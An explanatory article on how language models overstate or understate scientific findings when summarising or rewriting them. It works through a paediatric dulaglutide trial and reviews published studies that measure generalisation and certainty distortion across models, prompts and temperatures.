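# Training language models to separate what a finding shows from what it suggests

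## What a finding shows and what it suggests

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. Scientists, students, journalists and patients now use them to find out what research has established. A model's answer can make a result sound stronger, broader or more useful than the evidence allows, or it can add so many reservations to a solid result that the reader concludes nobody knows anything. Either mistake can do harm in medicine, because a doctor may give a drug to kinds of patients it was never tested on, or withhold one that works. The central question is whether a model can learn to report what the evidence supports while avoiding both mistakes.

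### One trial, three readings

Dulaglutide is a drug that adults with type 2 diabetes inject once a week to lower their blood sugar. In 2022 Silva Arslanian and colleagues published a trial of it in young people in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the abstract, the investigators randomly assigned 154 participants to weekly injections of a placebo, 0.75 mg of dulaglutide or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide. The participants were aged 10 to 17 and had a body-mass index above the 85th percentile, and most were already taking metformin, insulin or both. For 26 weeks neither they nor the investigators knew who was getting the drug.

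The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over a long period. It rose by 0.6 percentage points in the placebo group and fell by 0.6 and 0.9 points in the two dulaglutide groups. Among those on the drug, 51% got below 7.0%, compared with 14% on placebo. BMI hardly differed between the groups. Stomach and bowel complaints were more common on the drug. Eli Lilly, which makes dulaglutide, paid for the trial.

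The defensible core of a result is the strongest statement of it that the evidence supports, with its limits of population, time and measure. Here it would be something like this:

> In people aged 10 to 17 with type 2 diabetes and a high BMI, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks, with no detectable effect on BMI.

In that definition, the word "strongest" matters as much as the word "limits". "One study linked dulaglutide to some changes in blood sugar" stays within the limits, but it isn't the core because it leaves out the comparison with placebo and the direction of the change. The core can even include a number. Patrick Archdeacon (2022) reviewed the trial for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action* and reported a difference from placebo of 1.51 points for the higher dose and 1.19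 for the lower. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of effect that fit the data, ran from 0.92 to 2.10 and from 0.60 to 1.78. A different statistical model, used for the results in the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A Randomized, Double-Blind Study with an Open-Label Extension* (2022), gave 1.5 and 1.0, so "about one to one and a half points" fits the estimates from both models.

The investigators wrote "without an effect on BMI", but a non-significant difference does not by itself justify that claim. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but not for it. The confidence interval is more informative, and in the EU Clinical Trials Register it runs from 0.6 BMI units below placebo to 0.4 above for both doses combined. These differences are small relative to the participants'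 average starting BMI of about 34, so a large average effect within 26 weeks is very unlikely. No trial could show that the effect was exactly zero.

An optimistic extrapolation is a claim that makes a result sound stronger, wider or more useful than the study showed. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes a language model's summary of a trial, which called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. Human writers make such claims too, as in the HCPLive title *Dulaglutide effective safe for improving glucose control in pediatric type 2 diabetes*. Both the quoted phrase and the title leave out the doses, the trial's 26-week length and the comparison with placebo.

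Calling the drug "safe" goes further beyond the evidence. The investigators compared its safety profile with the one in adults and found the two consistent. The FDA's safety data covered 96.1 patient-years, as much exposure as 96 people taking the drug for a year each. That is enough to catch common side effects but far too little for rare ones. Under a rule of thumb from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which appears in *Missing data as data*, if nobody in a sample of *n* people has a given event, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. The trial assigned 103 people to dulaglutide at the start, so a harm that none of them suffered could still affect nearly 3 in 100. In the current US label, the FDA (2026) tells doctors to counsel patients about a possible risk of thyroid cancer. Tumours have appeared in rodents, but it is "unknown" whether the drug causes them in humans, according to the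 label's text in Guideline Central's *DULAGLUTIDE (Trulicity) Drug Information*. That wording is a decent way to state an unknown because it implies neither harm nor safety.

A pessimistic extrapolation also goes beyond the evidence, for example by treating an untested benefit as absent. In this trial, one such claim would be "Dulaglutide has no lasting value for young people, because no one tested it for longer than 26 weeks." The premise is wrong. *AWARD-PEDS* (McDermid, 2022) reports that participants continued to week 52, all knowingly taking the drug. Glycated haemoglobin fell by an average of 0.9 points in those who switched from placebo. In those who had taken dulaglutide from the start, it drifted up again but stayed below its starting level. The trial had no placebo group after week 26, so the size of any later benefit is uncertain.

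The inference would fail even if the premise were correct. The classic account of this mistake is Altman and Bland's *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). Their most striking example is clot-dissolving drugs, mainly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials had found a statistically significant effect, and most were too small to find one reliably. Together, the 24 trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland wrote that doctors were slow to appreciate this life-saving treatment because most of the individual trials looked "negative".

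### Four ways a claim can outrun its evidence

*From association to cause.* Two things can occur together without one causing the other. Randomisation addresses this by letting chance decide who gets the drug, so "dulaglutide lowered glycated haemoglobin" is a fair causal claim about the first 26 weeks. After that, the evidence for causal claims is weaker. The investigators thought the later upward drift was "likely to be related to" the fast progression of the disease in young people. This was reasonable because the placebo group had also worsened quickly. But a drug that was losing its effect would have produced much the same drift, and with no placebo group left, there was no direct way to tell the two explanations apart. A summary that drops "likely" presents a reasonable guess as an established cause.

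The opposite mistake is to reject a causal conclusion that the evidence supports. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal, including its strength and its consistency across studies. He insisted that none of them was indispensable. His example was a group of about a thousand nickel refiners and pensioners in South Wales. Over ten years, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one death expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. There had been no randomisation, and nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave hazard. Some later writers have still dismissed such evidence by demanding proof of causation. *Causality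 and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* calls this "taking refuge in causality".

A trial's results may not apply to people unlike its participants. This trial enrolled 15 children under 12 and 139 older participants, so "young people" mostly means teenagers. Results also don't carry over smoothly from one age group to another. Archdeacon noted that participants had about 37% less of the drug in their bodies than adults on the same dose, although the company's modelling had predicted more. The FDA has approved two higher doses for adults but still requires a separate trial of them in children.

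It would be just as wrong to say that the result applies only to the 154 people in the trial, since researchers run trials to learn how a treatment will work in other patients. The FDA's reviewers looked for differences in the effect by sex, age and race, saw no sign of any, and supported use in patients aged 10 and over with type 2 diabetes. Extending a result to new cases is legitimate when there are reasons to expect them to resemble the ones studied.

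*From tentative to certain.* Adults often lose weight on drugs of this class, but these participants did not. McDermid quoted the investigators as saying that the severity of the participants' diabetes "could potentially" make them more resistant to that effect. The trial never tested this explanation, so leaving out "could potentially" would present a hypothesis about adolescent biology as a fact.

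A model could also understate the same trial's result. The abstract opens with the statement that dulaglutide "may have efficacy" for blood sugar in young people, which was the right wording before the trial. The trial removed most of that doubt, so a model that copied the wording into its answer would be much too tentative.

"Dulaglutide did better than placebo" describes what happened, while "Doctors should prescribe dulaglutide" is advice that depends on things the trial did not measure, such as how the drug compares with other treatments. Archdeacon recommended approval based on more than the blood-sugar result. The FDA's reviewers also considered the drug's safety, animal data on puberty, and a study of whether children could use the injection pen without an adult. That last study found mistakes that could have caused harm, and the company rewrote its instructions. Under the resulting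 advice, patients start on 0.75 mg alongside diet and exercise, and can move up to 1.5 mg after at least four weeks if they need more blood-sugar control.

Someone can also hold back advice that the evidence already supports, or assume that a paper that doesn't discuss treatment is recommending against it. Hill's answer was that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this gives nobody "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have". Rosner (2015) used his answer as the epigraph to an article fifty years later.

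### True, faithful and warranted

People who check a model's answer often fail to distinguish between whether a claim is true, faithful or warranted. A true claim matches the world, a faithful claim matches the source the model is summarising, and a warranted claim matches the evidence, which the source may overstate. A claim can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, even when it is about a trial as straightforward as this one.

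| Claim | True? | Faithful to the abstract? | Warranted by the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| Dulaglutide had no effect on BMI | Unknown, if "no effect" means exactly zero | Yes, nearly word for word | Only if it means no large average effect within 26 weeks |
| Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment for young people | Perhaps, depending on what "safe" means | No | No |
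| Dulaglutide stops working after 26 weeks | The week-52 results suggest otherwise | No | No |

A claim can be true but unwarranted. Suppose someone had argued before the trial that dulaglutide would lower blood sugar in teenagers simply because it does so in adults. They would have been right. But the same reasoning would have predicted that teenagers lose weight on the drug and end up with about as much of it in their bodies as adults do, and the trial supported neither prediction. Before the trial, nobody could have known which of these predictions would hold. Whether a claim is warranted depends on how someone reached it and how often that kind of reasoning leads to false claims.

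*Statistical significance and its critics* applies the same test to the pessimistic error. Researchers who followed a rule of concluding "no effect" from every non-significant result would often miss real effects, so a conclusion reached by that rule is poorly warranted even when it is correct. In the streptokinase case, one small, inconclusive trial warranted neither the claim "streptokinase saves lives", which was true, nor the claim "streptokinase does not work", which was false.

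Rewarding a model only for truth also rewards lucky guesses, and rewarding it only for faithfulness teaches it to repeat its sources' exaggerations. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes that a scientific answer should give the claim the evidence supports and identify the stronger claim it does not. An answer about dulaglutide might add that the trial had no placebo comparison after 26 weeks.

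### Hedges, generics and how models learn to use them

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". A generic is a statement about a category that doesn't specify how many cases it covers. For example, "statins reduce cardiovascular events" could mean some patients, most of them or all.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, gave 432 people, 240 of them with graduate or professional degrees, one-sentence research conclusions written as a generic ("is"), in the past tense ("was") or with a hedge. Participants judged the generics to apply more widely than the other two, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. They rated the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the generics, and the hedged versions a little less credible. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics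 more narrowly than laypeople did, so the public can take a generic as a broader claim than the scientist who wrote it intended.

People preferred some hedges to others. Asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized result, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic, which ChatGPT-5 chose in 52% of its runs. Many participants disliked "might". One objected that a writer "doesn't need any study at all to say that", and a hedge can indeed be so weak that the sentence no longer reports what the study found.

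Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% to each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them should be true. Judging calibration therefore takes many answers. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If half the claims in a set are true, a model that gives 50% to every claim is perfectly calibrated on that set, but its answers don't help anyone tell which claims are true.

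Developers first train a model to predict text, then use examples, preferences or rewards to shape how it answers. This second stage, called post-training, may be one source of overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during this stage prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach the model to supply them, but they did not test this. A developer who rewarded caution without checking whether the evidence called for it could presumably teach the model to understate findings instead.

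A training run can involve far more answers than people could read, so developers often use a language model, called a model judge, to grade them. The judge needs to recognize how strong a claim is, and there is some evidence that it may not do this well. In the study by Peters and colleagues, both chatbots rated the research conclusions as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did. For ChatGPT-5, the gap in credibility was about one point out of five. Rating a sentence in a survey differs from checking it against a paper, but a judge with the same bias could easily accept "effective and safe" as a fair summary of 26 weeks of blood-sugar readings.

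## What changes when a model summarises or rewrites a finding

Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, wrote the summary that called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option". Peters and Chin-Yee tested it and nine other models, comparing 4,900 summaries with the research they summarised. They looked for overgeneralisation, where a claim in the summary covers more people, times or actions than the claim in the source. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, instead measured whether a rewritten sentence sounds more or less certain than the original. Both teams found that most models strengthen claims more often than they weaken them, though how much more often depends a lot on the model and the counting method.

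### How a summary gets broader

Peters and Chin-Yee took 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, plus 100 full medical articles. They coded a text as "generalised" if any of its conclusions made a generic claim, used the present tense, or gave advice.

The most common change was a shift to a generic claim. One abstract compared aspirin with enoxaparin, another drug that prevents blood clots, in patients having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. Aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of clots with symptoms within 90 days. Llama 3.3 wrote that "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations, omitting the 90-day limit and the restriction to patients with osteoarthritis.

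A study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". In ChatGPT-4o's version, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The coders recorded the change from past to present tense, but their coding scheme had no category for the more serious change from association to cause.

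Models rarely turned description into advice. When simply asked for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo did this for 5 of the 200 abstracts, compared with 51 shifts to generic claims and 41 to the present tense. In one case, an abstract said that its findings "have immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 wrote that these communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

Two researchers coded the texts, and a third recoded 100 of them without knowing who or what had written each one. Their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is high, partly because tense is easy to identify.

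The results also depend heavily on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee published separate counts of each kind of shift for the four older models, and in every condition the number of past-to-present shifts equals the total number of overgeneralised summaries. The definitions more or less guarantee this. A generic is in the present tense by definition, and advice nearly always is, so an abstract with no present-tense conclusion has no generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers make models summarise results in the past tense. That would bring the measured rate of overgeneralisation close to zero, but "dulaglutide was effective and safe in young people" would not be counted as overgeneralised, even though it overstates the trial.

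### Which models did it, and how often

The table gives the results for the six newer models, which Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025 on the 100 medical abstracts. "Broadened" means that the summary had a generalised conclusion and the abstract did not. "Narrowed" means the reverse.

| Model | Broadened, plain request | Narrowed, plain request | Broadened, accuracy request | Narrowed, accuracy request |
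|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 73 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 61 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 67 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Models had fewer chances to narrow a conclusion than to broaden one, because only 20 of the 100 abstracts had a generalised conclusion to begin with. This helps explain why narrowing was rare, which is the reason Peters and Chin-Yee give for concentrating on broadening. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the 80 conclusions it could have broadened and narrowed 15% of the 20 it could have narrowed, so it still clearly tended to broaden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened about 18% and narrowed 15%, which is not evidence of a tendency either way with so few abstracts. The older Claude 2, which summarised all 200 abstracts, broadened 10 out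 of a possible 92 and narrowed 13 out of a possible 108. Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion. The exceptions were the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Peters and Chin-Yee express most of their comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A generalised conclusion appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts (odds of 0.25) and 89% of Llama 3.3's plain summaries (odds of about 8), so the odds were about 32 times as high in the summaries. The regression, which adjusts for other factors, gives a ratio of 39. But 89% is only about four and a half times 20%. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* followed the paper's wording and reported that the likelihood had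 increased to 39 times, which is impossible for a probability that starts at 20%.

The same caution applies to the comparison with human experts. In *NEJM Journal Watch*, specialists summarise medical research for other clinicians. Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 articles that it had covered. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This ratio varied widely by model, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface to about 29 for DeepSeek. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. But specialists are a demanding standard, and a university press office, which has an incentive to exaggerate, might have done worse.

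Asking models to "stay faithful to the source material" and not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek changed most, from 29 broadened abstracts to 67, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 14 to 8. Another version of the request, which included an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

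Peters and Chin-Yee compare the backfire to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test this explanation. Longer summaries could also explain the backfire. A single present-tense conclusion is enough for a summary to count as generalised, so if the accuracy request produced longer and more detailed summaries, each would have had more chances to include one. The regressions did not control for length.

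Developers have since replaced all ten models, so these rates describe what models did in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models in the sample mostly did worse than older ones, but that trend should not be extended to today's models. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shifts did not reliably appear, although Grawitch calls this test of a single paper anecdotal. Related problems also appear to have outlasted the models in the study. *Faithful by Design* (2026) covers clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' worst fault was adding claims that had no basis in the trial record, and they tended to present results favourably.

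### A broader claim may still be warranted

Peters and Chin-Yee measured faithfulness to the source's wording, and they acknowledge that they did not assess whether any generalisation was warranted. Grawitch argues that this limits what the results can mean. Abstracts in elite medical journals are about the most cautious prose scientists write, and the discussion sections of the same papers routinely go further. If readers want a summary to tell them what a result means, it has to go somewhat beyond the abstract.

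Some of the coded examples support this objection. One abstract said that shedding of a herpes virus "was frequent" after a first genital infection, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it "is common". A doctor reading the abstract would draw the same conclusion, and there is no obvious reason to think the biology has changed since the study ended. Other examples, such as the claim that dulaglutide is safe, are much harder to defend.

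The measure can also miss unwarranted claims. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already contained a generalised conclusion. If that conclusion was unwarranted, a model that repeated it made no error on this measure, and a model that corrected it would have counted as narrowing. The measured rates could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of unwarranted claims, and finding out which requires checking the conclusions against the underlying data.

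Peters and Chin-Yee can fairly reply that a person who asks for a summary has usually not read the paper, and so cannot tell where the model has gone beyond the researchers' conclusion. Even a reasonable extension is a problem if the model presents it as the study's finding. Peters and colleagues found that lay readers took generics to apply more widely than most scientists did, so the risk is greater for lay readers.

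### Measuring how sure a sentence sounds

Many of the overgeneralised summaries still contained words such as "suggests" or "may", so a claim can become broader while staying hedged. A claim can also lose its hedge without becoming broader, and Belem and colleagues studied this second change. They use "certainty distortion" for a change in how sure a text sounds after a rewrite meant to preserve its meaning.

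Suppose that *c*(*x*) is the certainty that a text *x* expresses, from 0 to 1. The difference for one rewrite is

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original).

The rewrite has inflated the claim if δ is positive and deflated it if δ is negative. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero.

Belem and colleagues first tried to find δ by scoring each text separately and subtracting. They used classifiers that other researchers had trained on human ratings, but the scores bunched together at the top. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested the importance" of something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. So the team had a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly.

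The judge receives the original and the rewrite as Text A and Text B, without being told which is which. It reasons about the signs of certainty in each, then chooses from five options, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". The researchers then swap the order and ask again. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, they keep the weaker answer. If the answers favour different texts, they count the pair as a tie. Chatbots tend to rate scientific claims as more credible than people do, but direct comparison should cancel out a bias that raises both texts equally.

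To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare pairs from a set of 240. The annotators did not agree much with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge matched the annotators' average better than a typical annotator matched the average of the others, with rank correlations of 0.47 and 0.34 respectively. That is good enough for comparing models over hundreds of sentences, but it is weak support for a verdict on any one sentence.

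Belem and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the judge on sentences whose certainty they had altered. It detected 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. On 100 pairs that were supposed to match, it reported an increase in 9 and a decrease in 4. Some of those pairs may not have matched exactly, since three of the researchers often disagreed about them too. Still, a model that preserved certainty perfectly might show a distortion rate of roughly one in eight, which matters for interpreting the lower figures below.

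### How often certainty changes, and in which direction

The main experiment used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports, half of which the researchers had selected as uncertain. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

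| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

In a typical overstatement, Gemini took a sentence saying that the happiness people feel on having a child "may be strongest" the first time and wrote that it "is strongest" then. In the news task, Claude took a sentence saying that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make a wound regenerate and changed it to "Scientists have discovered".

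These percentages include every shift the judge detected, however slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the cases it called clear, the range for news fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Small changes in tone are very common, but serious ones happen in perhaps one rewrite in ten.

Most models inflated 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated, and in four of the five the imbalance remained under the stricter count. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 inflated and deflated about equally often on the science tasks, and Llama 3.3 deflated more than it inflated on the X-ray tasks. Some inflation is also inevitable in any set that includes very tentative sentences, because they can hardly become weaker. Belem and colleagues checked this by comparing equal numbers of very uncertain and very certain scientific sentences. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the uncertain ones,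 while the models weakened only 20% to 50% of the certain ones.

Deflating a claim can improve it. In one source sentence, researchers praised the "remarkable efficacy" of their own system for delivering a cancer drug, which they had tested on tumours grown in chicken eggs. In its news version, Claude wrote that the system "shows promise". This is less faithful to the source but almost certainly closer to what the evidence warrants. Certainty distortion, like the coding of generics, measures only faithfulness.

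Models changed certainty less often when they rewrote whole documents, but a larger share of the changes were increases. When they paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In full X-ray reports, the rate of change was 2% to 5%. Belem and colleagues have not validated this version of the judge against human readers, so the figures are provisional.

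### Repeated rewriting, larger models and human journalists

A finding may pass through several rewrites before anyone reads it. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for five rounds in total, and compared each version with the original. For the scientific sentences, nearly all the distortion happened in the first round. The X-ray sentences kept getting more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five, while deflation stayed flat. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each step is small, so a check that compared each version only with the previous one could easily miss the total change.

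The X-ray sentences may drift further because they contain more hedges that can be dropped. They had 4.84 words or phrases expressing uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. But the two sets differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Larger models were not reliably better. In the news task, distortion fell from 74.8% in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% in Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% in Opus 4.7. Gemini improved slightly, from 75.3% to 69.5%. In the GPT-5.4 family, distortion fell from 44.3% in the smallest model to 39.5%, then rose to 46.1% in the largest. The smallest GPT model inflated and deflated about equally often. The largest inflated 15.1% of the sentences and therefore deflated about 31%, so its more common error was making a finding sound too doubtful. Size made no consistent difference on X-ray paraphrases.

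The scientific sentences came from a dataset that pairs each one with a sentence from a real news story about the same finding. Belem and colleagues' judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of those pairs, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions. The comparison is not a fair one, as they point out, because the journalists had other information and other aims, and nobody had asked them to rewrite a particular sentence. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that models are merely reproducing the average habits of science journalism.

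### Why asking for the same certainty only partly works

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate (make things up), and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation in proportion, so one remained more common than the other. Only the third made them roughly equal.

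Out of every 100 paraphrases, the models originally inflated about 27 and deflated about 24. With all three instructions, they inflated about 19 and deflated about 21. The average shift is now close to zero because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but about 40 of the 100 paraphrases still overstate or understate their sources, so a reader who sees only one of them can still be misled.

Belem and colleagues conclude that prompting "rebalances errors rather than preventing them". This seems basically right, though slightly harsh, because the instructions did prevent some errors, mostly inflations, and some of the remaining 40% must be noise from the judge. An instruction can make a model less inclined to overstate in general without making it compare each rewrite with its source, which is how it would catch individual mistakes. Belem and colleagues suggest having a second program check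 several candidate rewrites and reject any that change the certainty.

Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy, by contrast, made things worse. One difference is that "preserve the degree of certainty" specifies the property that matters, while "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify what counts as an inaccuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two vaguer instructions also helped a little in the later study. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) reports that differences between prompts had only a minor effect on how factually faithful the summaries were.

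### A conflict over temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each word. At 0, the model takes the word it rates most probable, which engineers call greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they suggest that users choose 0 when the stakes are high. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortions of certainty by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and that most of the additional errors overstated certainty.

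The different measures could explain this. When Gemini changed "may be strongest" to "is strongest", both versions were in the present tense, so Peters and Chin-Yee's scheme would register no change of tense. When Claude changed "was frequent" to "is common", the tense changed but the certainty hardly did. So a model at temperature 0 might stick closely to its source's tense while dropping more of the hedges. This would also fit earlier work, cited by Belem and colleagues, in which lower temperatures reduced other kinds of distortion. But nobody has scored the same outputs on both measures, so this explanation is a guess.

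The studies also differ in other ways that could matter as much. Peters and Chin-Yee's evidence at temperature 0 comes from 400 of their 4,900 summaries. It excludes ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, which they used through websites that don't let the user set the temperature. Their models condensed whole abstracts, whereas those in the second study rewrote single sentences. The comparison temperature was 0.7 in the first study and 1, with the least probable words excluded, in the second. Running the same current models on the same abstracts at both temperatures, and scoring every output both ways, would probably settle the question. Until someone does this, there is little reason to expect a lower temperature to make a summary more faithful overall.

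### What might cause the shifts

Random selection of unlikely words can't be the only reason models inflate claims, because greedy decoding removes that randomness and made the problem worse. Compression explains only part of the inflation. Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate claims, as one would expect if hedges are among the first words cut. But several models still inflated claims in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

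A model might state a claim more firmly when it already "agrees" with it. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific claim, scored how strongly the answers supported or opposed it, and compared the scores with how the certainty had shifted. The correlation was about −0.1, which is negligible and in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Familiarity with a topic might still have an effect, though this experiment did not test it. A model trained on thousands of confident sentences about diet and disease could reproduce that phrasing whether or not it would endorse the claim. This might be why X-ray findings, which concern one patient the model had no prior information about, changed less often than scientific claims.

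Models learn how journalists write, and journalists often drop hedges. Rewriting findings as news produced more distortion than paraphrasing them. The models that adopted phrases like "Researchers have discovered", Claude and Gemini, had the highest distortion rates. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' "We find" and distorted least. Genre therefore probably accounts for part of the difference between the tasks, but it can't explain why up to 64% of plain scientific paraphrases changed in certainty, because that task didn't ask for news writing.

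In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may pick up overgeneralisation from their training texts, because human experts overgeneralise too. Peters adds that many summaries contained generalisations that were not in the articles being summarised. The two points are compatible if the model has learned a general habit of phrasing.

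*Post-training.* Hedged answers score lower in preference data, which gives some separate support to the suspicion that raters reward decisive answers. Peters and Chin-Yee also point to ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview and which overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because it is a single model and even a preview has been through a good deal of post-training. The Claude models had also been post-trained, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the abstracts. If post-training is the cause, the problem must be how particular developers do it.

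Belem and colleagues could not test this explanation, because all five of their main models had already been post-trained. The direct test would be to give one model the same sentences before and after post-training. The earlier version would need a few worked examples of the task, since it would not yet have learned to follow instructions.

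## When the paper or press release already overstates the result

A model that copied its source's exaggeration word for word would get a perfect score from both Peters and Chin-Yee and Belem and colleagues.

A 2002 trial compared how long two drugs kept advanced breast cancer from progressing in 400 postmenopausal women. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract with the drug names replaced by "treatment A" and "comparator B". The rate of progression was 8% lower on A, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The investigators concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B. A summary that repeats this conclusion is faithful to the abstract but not warranted, because the interval doesn't rule out that A is somewhat worse.

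Corrections to such a claim can easily go too far. Researchers who rewrote this abstract to remove the exaggeration wrote that A "was not more effective than comparator B", which treats a non-significant difference as evidence of no benefit. The trial did not establish which drug holds the disease back longer. This appears in neither the original conclusion nor the rewritten one, so a model would have to work it out from the numbers.

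### How often researchers and press offices exaggerate

Spin is reporting that makes a study's result look more favourable than the data support. It can be deliberate or careless. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) uses an earlier classification that sorts spin into three groups: reporting results selectively, for example by leaving out a disappointing outcome; drawing the wrong conclusion from correctly reported data; and extending the result to people who were not studied.

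In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues measured how common this is. Of 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006, 72 had a clearly identified main outcome that was not statistically significant. Two readers checked each of these 72 reports using a standard form and found spin in the conclusions of 42 abstracts, or 58% (95% confidence interval 46% to 70%). In 17 abstracts the conclusions discussed only how well the treatment worked. Ajdovec and colleagues cite later audits in various medical fields that found rates between 47% and 71%. These figures cover only trials whose main outcome was not statistically significant, where the temptation to overstate is greatest, so the rate for medical papers in general could be much lower.

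Press offices add exaggerations of their own. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles and 668 news stories. It looked for three kinds of claim that went further than the article. It graded causal claims by strength, so that "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "increases cancer risk".

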